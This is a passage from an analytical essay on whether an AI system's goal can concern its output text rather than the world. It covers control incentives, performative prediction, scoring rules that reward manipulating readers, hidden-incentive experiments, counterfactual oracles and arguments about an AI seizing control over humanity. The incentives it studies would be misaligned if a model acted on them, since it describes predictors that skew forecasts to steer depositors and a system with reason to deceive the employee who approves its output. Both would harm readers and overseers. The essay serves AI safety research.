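Everitt and colleagues then define an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to change how well its goal is fulfilled. Formally, let U be the utility, X the variable, and d some alternative choice. U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual choice affected everything else in the usual way. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for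 every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U, given what the agent observes.

Suppose the bank has a 90 percent chance of surviving if the line reads "sound" and a 40 percent chance if it reads "at risk", entirely because of how depositors react. If utility is 1 when the line reads "sound" and 0 otherwise, the best choice is "sound", which gives a utility of 1. If the line still read "sound" but the depositors reacted as they would have to "at risk", the bank's chance of surviving would fall to 40 percent. Utility would still be 1, so there is no control incentive on the depositors.

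If utility is instead 1 when the bank survives and 0 when it fails, the best choice is again "sound", with an expected utility of 0.9. The same substitution lowers this to 0.4, so there is a control incentive on the depositors. Both systems publish the same word and affect the depositors in the same way, but this effect raises expected utility only for the system whose utility depends on the bank's survival.

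We can sometimes rule out a control incentive from the diagram alone, without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive on X if and only if some directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that the agent cannot influence X if no path leads from the decision to X, and gains nothing by influencing X if no path leads from X to utility. In the first bank diagram, a path leads from the choice to the depositors but none leads from the depositors to utility, so the diagram permits no control incentive on the depositors.

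This criterion sorts the earlier cases correctly:

| Target | When the outcome is settled | What lies between the string and utility |
|---|---|---|
| the line reads "sound" | when the line appears | nothing |
| the couplet rhymes | several tokens after the model picks the rhyme | nothing |
| the file is gone | milliseconds after the command | the file |
| the bank survives | by evening | the depositors and the bank |

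Adding detail to the diagram no longer causes trouble. If we insert screens, eyes and beliefs between the string and the depositors, the survival goal's path gets longer but still includes the depositors. For the goal of publishing "sound", all the new variables are on the side branch. Removing detail can still mislead. If we merged the string and the depositors into a single node called "publication", the two goals would look much more alike, so the diagram has to show the string separately from anything that reads it.

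Under the theorem, a path shows only that a control incentive is possible, and whether there is one depends on the numbers. If withdrawals never threatened the bank, a system that aimed at the bank's survival would have no incentive to calm depositors. Everitt and colleagues also note that the diagrams do not show the relative strength of incentives, and that the causal relationships have to be known in advance. The definition does not cover side effects, so every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way even though there is no incentive to do so. For example, anyone who successfully pursues the goal of publishing "sound" will calm the depositors.

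### Taking one path out of a goal

If goals differ in the causal paths they depend on, a developer may be able to change a goal by cutting a path. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. One path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may benefit from changing those opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, so that the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward. This effectively moves the utility closer to the output, because a fixed model can score the posts without anyone seeing them.

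Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They focus on what they call delicate parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what outcome we want. A person's political beliefs may be an example. They remove the system's incentive to influence beliefs at all, rather than trying to specify the right beliefs and reward the system for producing them.

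Their method starts from a default action. For each action the system might take, the developer estimates the utility that would result if the delicate variables behaved as they would under the default action, while everything else responded to the new one. The system then optimises this quantity, called a path-specific objective, instead of the ordinary utility. It gains nothing by influencing the delicate variables, because the calculation ignores that influence.

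In a small example from the paper, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent does so and collects 10. If the developer treats the person's position as delicate, and calculates rewards as though the person were still on the path, the short route is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. The agent still responds to where the person is. When the researchers gave it a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged the person by accident, and then took the short route because it was now open.

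In the bank example, we could remove the path through the depositors and keep others. Suppose the bank's managers also read the line, and a warning prompts them to borrow extra cash. If the depositors behaved as they do on a morning with no announcement, the bank would have an 80 percent chance of surviving after "sound" and a 90 percent chance after "at risk". A system that optimises this path-specific objective will publish "at risk". Its goal is still about the world, since it depends on the managers and the bank, but the system has no incentive to influence the depositors. So some goals fall between a goal about text alone and a goal that depends on everything the text affects.

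The depositors will read the warning anyway, and if they panic, the bank may be more likely to fail than if the system had published nothing. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In their example, making a user type a whole phrase before deleting files prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete them, whereas a secret password helps with both. Removing an incentive is like removing the person with bad intentions, so it helps most where accidents are already unlikely.

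In a simulated recommendation system where users become more interested in whatever topics they see, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method also requires someone to draw the causal graph, which is difficult in real settings "where it is unclear how to carve up reality". They have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question, and observe it at least in part, which is hard if it is somebody's beliefs. Except for effects over a single time-step, experiments alone are generally not enough to estimate the quantity the system should optimise, though it can be calculated in a simulation or under further assumptions. These limitations are serious for anyone who wants to build such a system. They matter less for the argument about strings, because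 the method only has to show that we can coherently separate a goal that works through readers from one that does not, even when both systems' outputs affect those readers.

### If the readers changed

A causal diagram shows what would benefit an agent that pursued a given objective optimally, but not which objective a particular system has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies would benefit from influencing a variable, and intentions, which concern why the agent chose its policy. Both require a path from the decision through the variable to utility. If no such path runs through the depositors' reaction, the system has no control incentive on that reaction and does not intend to influence it. If there is such a path, we still need to find out whether the reaction explains the system's choice.

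One way to tell whether the system's target is the string itself or the bank's survival is to imagine that depositors reverse their reactions. Suppose they came to read "sound" as a warning, perhaps because several banks had failed soon after publishing it, and came to find "at risk" reassuring. The system would still output "sound" if its target is that the line reads "sound", but would switch to "at risk" if its target is the bank's survival.

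This test is sharper than the earlier one, in which the system comes to believe that the line would calm nobody. In the earlier test, a system that aims at the bank's survival might still publish "sound" because it has no reason to do anything else. After the reversal, it has a reason to publish the opposite.

The test has a counterpart in the diagrams. We add a variable for how depositors interpret the word "sound", with one arrow to their reaction and another to the system's choice, since the system can observe it. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, and show that this is possible only if the variable reaches the decision through an observation that is useful for the objective. In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. If gender carries no information about grades, an optimal predictor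 need not respond to it, even if it appears on the application form. Similarly, the meaning depositors attach to "sound" is useless information if utility depends only on the string, but it may determine the best choice if utility depends on the bank.

For the same reason, the test works only if the system can learn about the reversal. If nothing in its context mentions the change, either kind of system will behave as before, so we cannot conclude that the system's goal is about text.

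A change of string can also mislead. Suppose a system's only goal is to tell depositors the truth about the bank in words they understand. Once "sound" has come to mean danger, this system would also stop using it for a healthy bank, although it isn't trying to influence withdrawals. We can distinguish this goal from the goal of keeping the bank alive by supposing that the regulator has also frozen all accounts for the day, so depositors' beliefs can't affect the bank. A system whose only goal is the bank's survival then has no reason to prefer either word, but a system whose goal is for depositors to understand the truth still does. So the basic test can show that a goal depends on something about the readers, but not exactly what.

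Philosophers of mind ask a similar question about perception. When a frog sees a fly, light from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image causes a brain state that makes the frog dart out its tongue. Why is this state about the fly and not about the image, which is closer? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two answers that do not depend on distance. For Ruth Millikan, the state represents whatever has to be there for the frog's prey-catching mechanism to do its job in the normal way, and the frog is fed by the fly, not the image. Karen Neander answers that evolution selected the visual system to respond to images as a means of responding to objects. In the bank example, too, it matters whether the string is a means to something further. But these theories depend on a history of selection, whereas the reversed-reader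 test depends on what a system would do now, and the two can disagree. Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. The trait spread only because it keeps them away from predators in the valley. If we planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk up to it. Pietroski concludes that they want to see red, while Millikan accepts that on her theory their brain state represents the absence of predators. Similarly, developers might have selected a model because its announcements kept banks open, and yet it might go on publishing "sound" after the word had begun to cause panics. The test is a better guide than the history for predicting what the model will do.

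### The causes of the string

An objector may point out that we have considered only what comes after the string. The inscription also has physical causes, such as working memory, electricity and a network connection, so the goal of publishing "sound" depends on many physical facts besides the string.

This is correct, and the diagrams make it easy to see. If we draw the steps between choice and string, we get:

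choice → memory → network → string → utility

The causal path to utility passes through the memory and the network, so even a goal about text can give a system an incentive to control them. A defender of the distinction therefore cannot say that such a system has no reason to influence anything physical.

Electricity is a little different. It affects whether the string appears, but in the simple bank example the system's choice of a word does not affect the power supply before the line is out. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has "value of control" if an agent would benefit from being able to set it, and they distinguish this from the agent actually being able to influence the variable through its decision. In the recommendation example, the user's original opinions have value of control, since other opinions might have produced more clicks, but no post can change what the user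 already thought. The same is true of electricity as long as the system can only choose a word. If we give the system tools, so that it can switch on a backup generator before publishing, its decision can affect the string through the power supply, and there may be a control incentive.

The causal path from the model's choice to the line it produces can also run through people. In the earlier example, an employee had to approve each line, so the model had a reason to deceive her. If the target is that the line stay on the website until evening, protecting the line becomes a means to that goal, and anyone who might take it down matters too.

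So the defender has to give up the idea that a text-directed goal is safe because it gives a system no reason to influence people or machines. It may give such a reason wherever people or machines help determine which string appears. The defender can still claim, more narrowly, that if the target is a single line, nothing the depositors do after it appears can make the system more or less successful. A system whose goal is the bank's survival, by contrast, still depends on them until evening.

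Any such conclusion depends on the accuracy of the diagram. If the person who draws the bank diagram forgets to include the employee, the diagram will show no incentive to deceive her, even if the system has learned that its lines appear only when she approves them.

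## Predictions that change what they predict

Causal position separates the goal of publishing "sound" from the goal of saving the bank, but the accuracy goal is harder to place. Whether a forecast is correct depends on both the string and the bank, and the string affects the bank. The diagram for this goal has two paths to utility:

choice → string → utility

string → depositors → bank → utility

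The second path runs through the depositors, so the diagram allows a control incentive on them. But someone who only wants to forecast correctly doesn't seem to be trying to influence anyone.

According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring forecasts assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption that McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. This is reasonable for weather forecasts, because rain doesn't depend on what forecasters publish, but less reasonable for forecasts about banks.

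Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. Its characters disagree about whether the machine will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that come true because people believe them. The blog post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful enough predictor would make them. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks such a system what she will do. If it predicts that she will publicly denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. Either prediction would be correct, and the post claimed that the system would pick whichever outcome was simpler to predict. Its author later concluded that the argument was wrong. Explaining why requires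 separating several possible meanings of "aiming at accuracy".

### Three forecasts for one bank

Suppose the model now publishes a probability p that the bank will fail by evening, instead of a word. If it publishes nothing, the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it publishes p, some depositors withdraw their money, and the probability of failure becomes

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

One kind of predictor estimates the probability of failure as if nobody would read its forecast, and reports 0.1. Depositors then read the forecast, and the true probability rises to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17.

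A self-consistent predictor looks for a figure that will still be right after publication. This requires p = 0.1 + 0.7p, so 0.3p = 0.1 and p = 1/3. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

The last predictor minimises its expected squared error. If the bank fails, the squared error is (1 − p)², and if the bank survives, it is p². Weighting each by its probability gives

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p² = 0.1 + 0.5p − 0.4p²

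This is 0.1 at p = 0. It rises until p = 0.625 and then falls, but only to 0.2 at p = 1. The best report is therefore 0, and the bank then fails with probability 0.1.

| Predictor | Report | Probability of failure after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores its effects | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| seeks self-consistency | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| minimises expected squared error | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

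The predictor with the best expected score publishes the figure furthest from the truth. The expected squared error is f(1 − f) + (f − p)², where f is short for f(p). The first term measures how uncertain it is whether the bank will fail, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. At the fixed point the forecast is exactly right, but the uncertainty about the bank makes the first term 0.222. Reporting 0 adds 0.01 for being wrong, but it keeps depositors calm, which reduces the first term to 0.09.

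So only the predictor that minimises expected squared error chooses its report for the report's effects. The predictor that ignores those effects would report 0.1 however depositors reacted. The self-consistent predictor takes their reaction into account, but only to work out what will be true. It reports 1/3 even though a report of 0 would score better and make the bank safer. A system can therefore predict what its output will do without choosing the output for that reason.

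The reversed-reader test does not distinguish these last two, because both would change their reports if depositors reacted differently. Of the two, only the error-minimising predictor publishes a figure it expects to be wrong. If nobody could see the forecasts, f(p) would be 0.1 whatever the model reported, and all three predictors would report 0.1.

In this example, the forecast's influence is welcome because the bank is safest when the forecast is 0. But if the bank were weaker, with f(p) = 0.25 + 0.7p, reporting 0 would give an expected squared error of 0.25. Reporting 1 would make the bank fail with probability 0.95 and give an expected squared error of only 0.05. The same predictor would therefore announce certain failure and nearly always be right. With this slope, the best report switches from 0 to 1 once the probability of failure after a report of 0 exceeds 15 percent. Squared error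 gives the predictor no reason to prefer that the bank survive, because certain failure is as easy to predict as certain survival.

### Whether a better scoring rule would help

Replacing squared error with the logarithmic score, which developers use to pretrain language models, does not solve the problem. Both scoring rules are "strictly proper", meaning that when forecasts have no effects, a forecaster always expects to do best by reporting what they actually believe. Under the logarithmic score, the best report for the original bank is about 0.04, after which the bank fails with a probability of about 0.13. This report is less extreme than 0, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster without limit for calling something impossible that then happens, but it is still too low.

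Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is a general problem for performative predictions, which are predictions that influence the outcome they are about. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent report where a different report has a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best report is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at the extremes where some outcome gets a probability of zero. Roughly, a small error at a self-consistent report barely lowers the expected score, while a small change in the outcome can usually raise it by more.

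Oesterheld and colleagues find a partial solution for forecasts with two possible outcomes. If we know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, we can design a scoring rule under which the best report is as close to the truth as we like. But they prove that any such rule must penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might be much worse at predicting some probabilities than others. The partial solution doesn't extend to three or more outcomes, where no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain level.

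They also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, scored by squared error, under 948 randomly generated relationships between forecasts and outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities, each a list of five numbers, was 0.1 on average. These were toy models, so the result is weak evidence about real forecasters, but it suggests that the bank example is not a rare exception.

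More than one forecast can be self-consistent, so a predictor may still have to choose among them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be exactly right if published. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, and 0.24 at 60 percent. A predictor that considered only self-consistent forecasts, and chose the one with the lowest expected error, would be indifferent between a 10 percent chance of a run and a 90 percent chance. It would never mislead anyone about the probabilities, but it would still be choosing its forecast for its effects.

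*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Chan adds audits to the usual model of forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive.

### How a predictor learns from its effects

So far we have assumed each predictor already knows how depositors will react. Most machine learning systems start without this knowledge and learn from data, and how they learn affects which of the three forecasts they end up making.

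*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard framework. One of its examples is a bank that predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In general, a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and its "performative risk" is its expected loss on these data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has produced. Only performative optimality accounts for the different data that a different model would have produced. In the bank example, reporting 0 is optimal and reporting 1/3 is stable.

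Retraining tends to produce stable models. Suppose developers train the bank's model on data from before the model published anything, so it reports 0.1. They watch many similar mornings, find that the bank fails 17 percent of the time, and retrain the model to report 0.17. The failure rate then rises to about 22 percent, and after another round to about 25 percent. Each round closes 30 percent of the remaining gap between the report and 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is well behaved enough and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss eventually gets close to what the best single choice would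 have achieved in hindsight.

This process more than triples the probability of failure compared with publishing nothing, even though no step selects a forecast for its effects. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) likewise warns that an AI system with no awareness of its own situation could produce a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. A stable prediction is also not always a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

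The two ways of learning can move the same forecast in opposite directions, even when they use the same measure of accuracy. Suppose the model currently reports 0.1, and developers adjust the report slightly to reduce squared error. If they treat the observed failure rate as fixed, the slope of the error is 2(p − f(p)) = 2(0.1 − 0.17) = −0.14, so they raise the report. If they also count the effect of the report on the bank, the slope is 0.5 − 0.8p = 0.42, so they lower it. The difference between the slopes, 0.7(1 − 2p), comes from the report's influence on depositors.

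*Predictors as Agents* also went wrong here. Its correction describes a model that gives prediction A a probability of 70 percent and prediction B a probability of 30 percent, where each comes true if the model makes it. A then happens 70 percent of the time, and the model learns to match what it observes. If B is easier to predict in detail, the model will get better at predicting those details, but this gives it no reason to predict B more often. According to the correction, some drift should still occur because learning may favour simpler predictions. That drift would come from a bias in how the model fits the data, not from the model choosing outcomes because they lead to a better score.

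### Why pretraining does not reward influence

Pretraining resembles the step that treats the failure rate as fixed, because the model's predictions cannot change the text it is trained on. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind.

An example adapted from a reader's comment on the essay shows what this rules out. Suppose that in the training texts "sound" is always followed by "as usual", while the words after "at risk" vary widely. If the model could steer the text, it could make its later predictions easier by choosing "sound" more often. But when a training text reads "at risk", the next context contains those words whatever the model predicted, so giving "sound" too high a probability would only make the score worse.

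Pretraining can make a model think more than one token ahead. Predicting the next move in a record of a chess game may require working out how the opponent would reply. The design of language models also encourages preparation for later tokens. When a model predicts a token, it can use the results of computations it made at earlier positions, and training adjusts those earlier computations to make them useful later. According to the essay, when a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, models immediately begin retrieving facts such as its location, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location may matter only several words later. The essay also describes informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in which the researchers blocked this kind of preparation. Blocking it reduced performance minimally in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but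 the researchers published no figures.

A model can thus give up a little accuracy on one token to predict a later one better, or plan a rhyme several words ahead, without any incentive to change which text it will have to predict. Looking ahead helps it predict a text that someone else has already finished, even though it has no influence over that text.

Consequence-blind training also places few limits on what the model writes. If the training data include statements by press officers who call their bank "sound" to prevent a panic, the model may learn to write the same thing without sharing their aim, and could mislead readers just as badly.

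The assumption that the text is independent of the model fails for text that someone wrote in response to the model. Training data increasingly contain text that language models wrote or influenced, so a model's forecasts can affect later training data, as when developers retrained the bank's model. The essay's author adds that model-generated text drifts away from human text in recognisable ways, and that larger models often seem to detect their own output. Several readers were sceptical and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

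Reinforcement learning can remove the blindness altogether. If developers publish each forecast, wait until evening and reward the model for low squared error, the expected reward includes the forecast's effect on the depositors. Training will push the report towards 0, because reports that calm depositors get higher rewards. This doesn't happen if a fixed reward model scores the forecast before anyone reads it.

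Even if the training is consequence-blind, the resulting model may not be. When developers score the bank's model only on past mornings, when no forecast could have had an effect, all three of our predictors report 0.1 and receive the same score. Training therefore neither favors nor penalizes the one that would later exploit its influence. Whether such a predictor is likely to arise anyway depends on which internal computations training tends to find, and developers cannot determine this from the score.

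### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which learning methods exploit their influence on future data. They call an incentive "hidden" if influencing the data would improve performance but the system would not learn to do so.

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict, which lowers the later error. A system trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error, did not learn to do this.

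The researchers then added population-based training, in which several copies of a system learn side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with duplicates of the best 20 percent and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad prediction, although the measure of error had not changed. A copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier task afterwards, so it was more likely to be kept.

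The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Simple algorithms did, but systems trained with population-based training often cooperated. So did some systems that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action, even without a population. In three of five runs, they kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues explain that such a system usually repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it is usually also receiving the reward for cooperating in the previous round. Its estimates therefore credit that reward to the current action instead of the earlier one.

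They tried to fix this by rotating the systems through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever system came next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the simple algorithms, but with ten systems and selection after every step, the systems still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The fix, rotating the systems, worked less well in a simulated news service and did not solve the problem there. In this simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and it sped up changes in which users stayed. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 percent accurate.

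Krueger and colleagues designed these effects into the simulation, so the results do not measure how much real recommendation systems change their users. They do show that a consequence-blind learning step is not enough if something else selects among the models it produces. Suppose a company trains many bank forecasters on old data and then keeps those with the best records after publication. A forecaster that always reports 0 has an expected error of 0.100, compared with 0.146 for one that reports 0.1. The company will tend to keep the one that reports 0, even if neither forecaster represents depositors. The company's choice of models then selects for effects, and the surviving forecaster may go on reporting 0 after depositors have stopped reading it.

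The prisoner's dilemma test compares learning algorithms, so it is harder to apply to a finished language model. If a prompt describes the payoffs and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating people who cooperate. Developers could instead train the model further on the immediate reward alone and see whether it still cooperates. Continued cooperation would be harder to explain as imitation, but a capable model might recognise the test from papers in its training data.

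### Answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to score a predictor only when its answer could not have had any effect. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this for oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its users into releasing it if this increased its reward.

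In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a random event occasionally "erases" the answer, so that no person ever sees it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle receives no reward, and its operators shut it down before reading the answer. The reward is I × S, where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. They call this a counterfactual oracle, because the answers we read are predictions about a world in which nobody read them.

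In the bank example, only mornings with an erasure affect the reward, and on those mornings the bank fails with probability 0.1 whatever the oracle predicts. The expected squared error is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p² = 0.1 − 0.2p + p², which is lowest at p = 0.1. The oracle therefore behaves like the predictor that ignores its effects, even if it accurately models how depositors would react. In a causal diagram, the design cuts the path from the string through the depositors to utility.

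The drawback is that the answer may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction was erased, the first company earned 25, the second 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the prediction. So if the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, publishing the prediction raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. The bank's forecast of 0.1 is also wrong once published, because the true figure becomes 0.17.

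Whether this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that defeat themselves. "The bank will fail this evening if nobody hears this warning" is useful because someone may hear it and act. But a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will fail now that everyone has read the forecast needs a prediction that accounts for how readers will react.

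Erasure also has practical limits. An automatic system has to be able to check the answer after an erasure, which is easy for a share price and hard for the quality of a research proposal. If we ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to carry out the treatment even though the answer has been erased. The operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they do, the first oracle will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer will again influence the outcome being predicted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so no real answers need to be discarded.

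Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. Its users do read these answers, so the designers should avoid questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely. A yes-or-no question about the bank would still be a bad choice, because either answer might change what the depositors do.

### Scientist AI

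The counterfactual oracle might have a goal that extends beyond its answers, but its design ensures that manipulation does not serve that goal. Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor that Bengio and his co-authors propose, should have no such goal.

In the 2025 version, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. An election forecast would then leave out how voters might respond to it. In the bank example, this approach again gives 0.1.

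The 2026 version puts more weight on training. Bengio and colleagues call training "consequence-invariant" if its objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's initial assumptions. They rule out any feedback loop in which the system's published outputs produce new training signals or deployment results influence which predictor the developers choose next. This condition would forbid the company from choosing bank forecasters by their published record or retraining them on data from the mornings after their forecasts were published.

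Bengio and colleagues also change the data before training, using a separate process that marks most sources as claims. The dataset would record that a press officer said "the bank is sound" on a particular date, rather than record the statement as a fact. The predictor then has to explain why the officer said it, and one explanation is that the officer wanted to prevent a panic. Marking the data this way is meant to stop the system from adopting the aims of the people whose text it learns from. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process has to achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

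Their main safety result concerns whether consequence-blind training might still produce a predictor that pursues effects. They argue that forecasts could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors across many questions, that predictors which make such errors are extremely rare among all possible predictors, and that nothing in the training signal favours them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument is stronger for a plot that depends on hundreds of answers than for the bank, where one wrong number can be enough. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse accurate predictions. They measure danger by what the system could reasonably have inferred from its data, which may not include the hazard.

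An honest predictor might still harm the bank by publishing 0.1, so the proposal adds a guardrail that checks each answer before release. It estimates how much more likely a specified harm would be if the system published the answer than if it stayed silent. Publishing 0.1 raises the probability that the bank fails from 0.1 to 0.17, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If this factor exceeds the developers' limit, the system withholds the forecast.

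The predictor still doesn't choose its answers for their effects, but the complete system publishes or withholds a string partly because of what depositors would do, so it has a limited goal about the world. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want any such goal to be written in code that people can inspect. But if depositors learn that the system withholds forecasts that might start a run, they may take a missing forecast as a warning, and the probability of failure without a forecast will no longer be 0.1. The guardrail's comparison would then have to include how depositors interpret a missing forecast.

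*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a safe system and argues that it needs independent verification and operational controls. In the bank example, these safeguards would have to cover how developers collect new training data and choose which forecasters to keep, since either could reward influencing depositors even if the original training did not.

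## Whether the system models its output as part of the world

A forecaster may ignore depositors because its training never rewarded it for influencing them, or because its model of the world doesn't include anyone reading its forecasts. The second possibility suggests another way to defend the distinction between goals about text and goals about the world. The objector is right that every output is a physical event with effects, but a system chooses its outputs using its own model of what they do, and that model may leave out most of those effects.

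On this proposal, a system's goal is about text if its model of what its outputs affect ends where the computation ends. The goal is about the world if the model also includes depositors who read the line and withdraw their money.

### A boundary around the computation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this boundary would be very narrow for some systems. They conclude that advanced imitation learners, which developers train to predict what a human would do, would probably not cause human extinction. Their simplest reason is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very bad imitation of a human.

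Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, which they trace to a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky and call the Attention Director Argument, goes roughly as follows. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about next. The part of the system that makes these decisions, which they call the subagent, must aim at an accurate prediction. An agent can achieve most goals best by first gaining complete control over humanity and then directing all available resources to the goal. The subagent will recognise this and try to do it. If the argument works, even a goal about a single output gives the system a reason to act on the rest of the world.

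Cohen and Hutter point out that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which controlling humanity is less obviously useful. But their main reply concerns what the subagent believes. It needs some model of what its actions do, where an "action" is a choice about what to compute next. In Model N, an action affects the computation that produces the prediction and nothing else, and the model stops when that computation finishes. In Model M, an action changes the state of a computer on Earth, and may affect the rest of the planet through it. Their argument that the subagent will use Model N has five steps:

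1. The subagent's actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ended.
2. So Model N can account for everything the subagent has observed about the consequences of its actions.
3. Model N is much simpler than Model M.
4. An agent is unlikely to take a model seriously if a much simpler one explains the past equally well.
5. So the subagent will not believe that its actions affect the outside world.

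The first step relies on engineers going to great lengths to make the physical machine follow its program, whatever the program is. Some unusual computations might still affect the surroundings through side channels, which are unintended physical routes out of the machine. But the first such effect is unlikely to happen by accident, and the subagent has no reason to attempt one unless it already believes that its actions can affect the outside world.

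The second step relies on the subagent's goal. Nothing that happens after the prediction is output affects how accurate an imitation it is, so the subagent doesn't need a model of later events. Cohen and Hutter add that training would probably not produce a subagent with such a model, since the extra work would not help the predictor.

Suppose the preference for simplicity halves a model's initial probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If Model M takes 20 more bits than Model N, then N starts out about a million times as probable. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but whatever the ratio is, it stays the same as long as both models predict the subagent's observations equally well.

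### Why a model of Earth is not enough

The third step is the least obvious. To imitate people well, a system has to know a great deal about Earth, including facts about computers, language models and banks. Cohen and Hutter accept that the subagent needs to understand the outside world in either case, but only Model M has to specify how the subagent's own actions change that world. So a system with a good model of Earth doesn't necessarily have Model M.

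One reason this requires something extra is that choosing involves considering actions the subagent will never take. A perfect description of Earth would include the computer and everything the subagent actually does. But a complete record of a morning on which a model published "sound" does not show how depositors would have reacted to "at risk". To find out, we have to change the record so that the computer's memory holds "at risk" instead, and then work out what follows. Cohen and Hutter call this performing surgery on the model of Earth.

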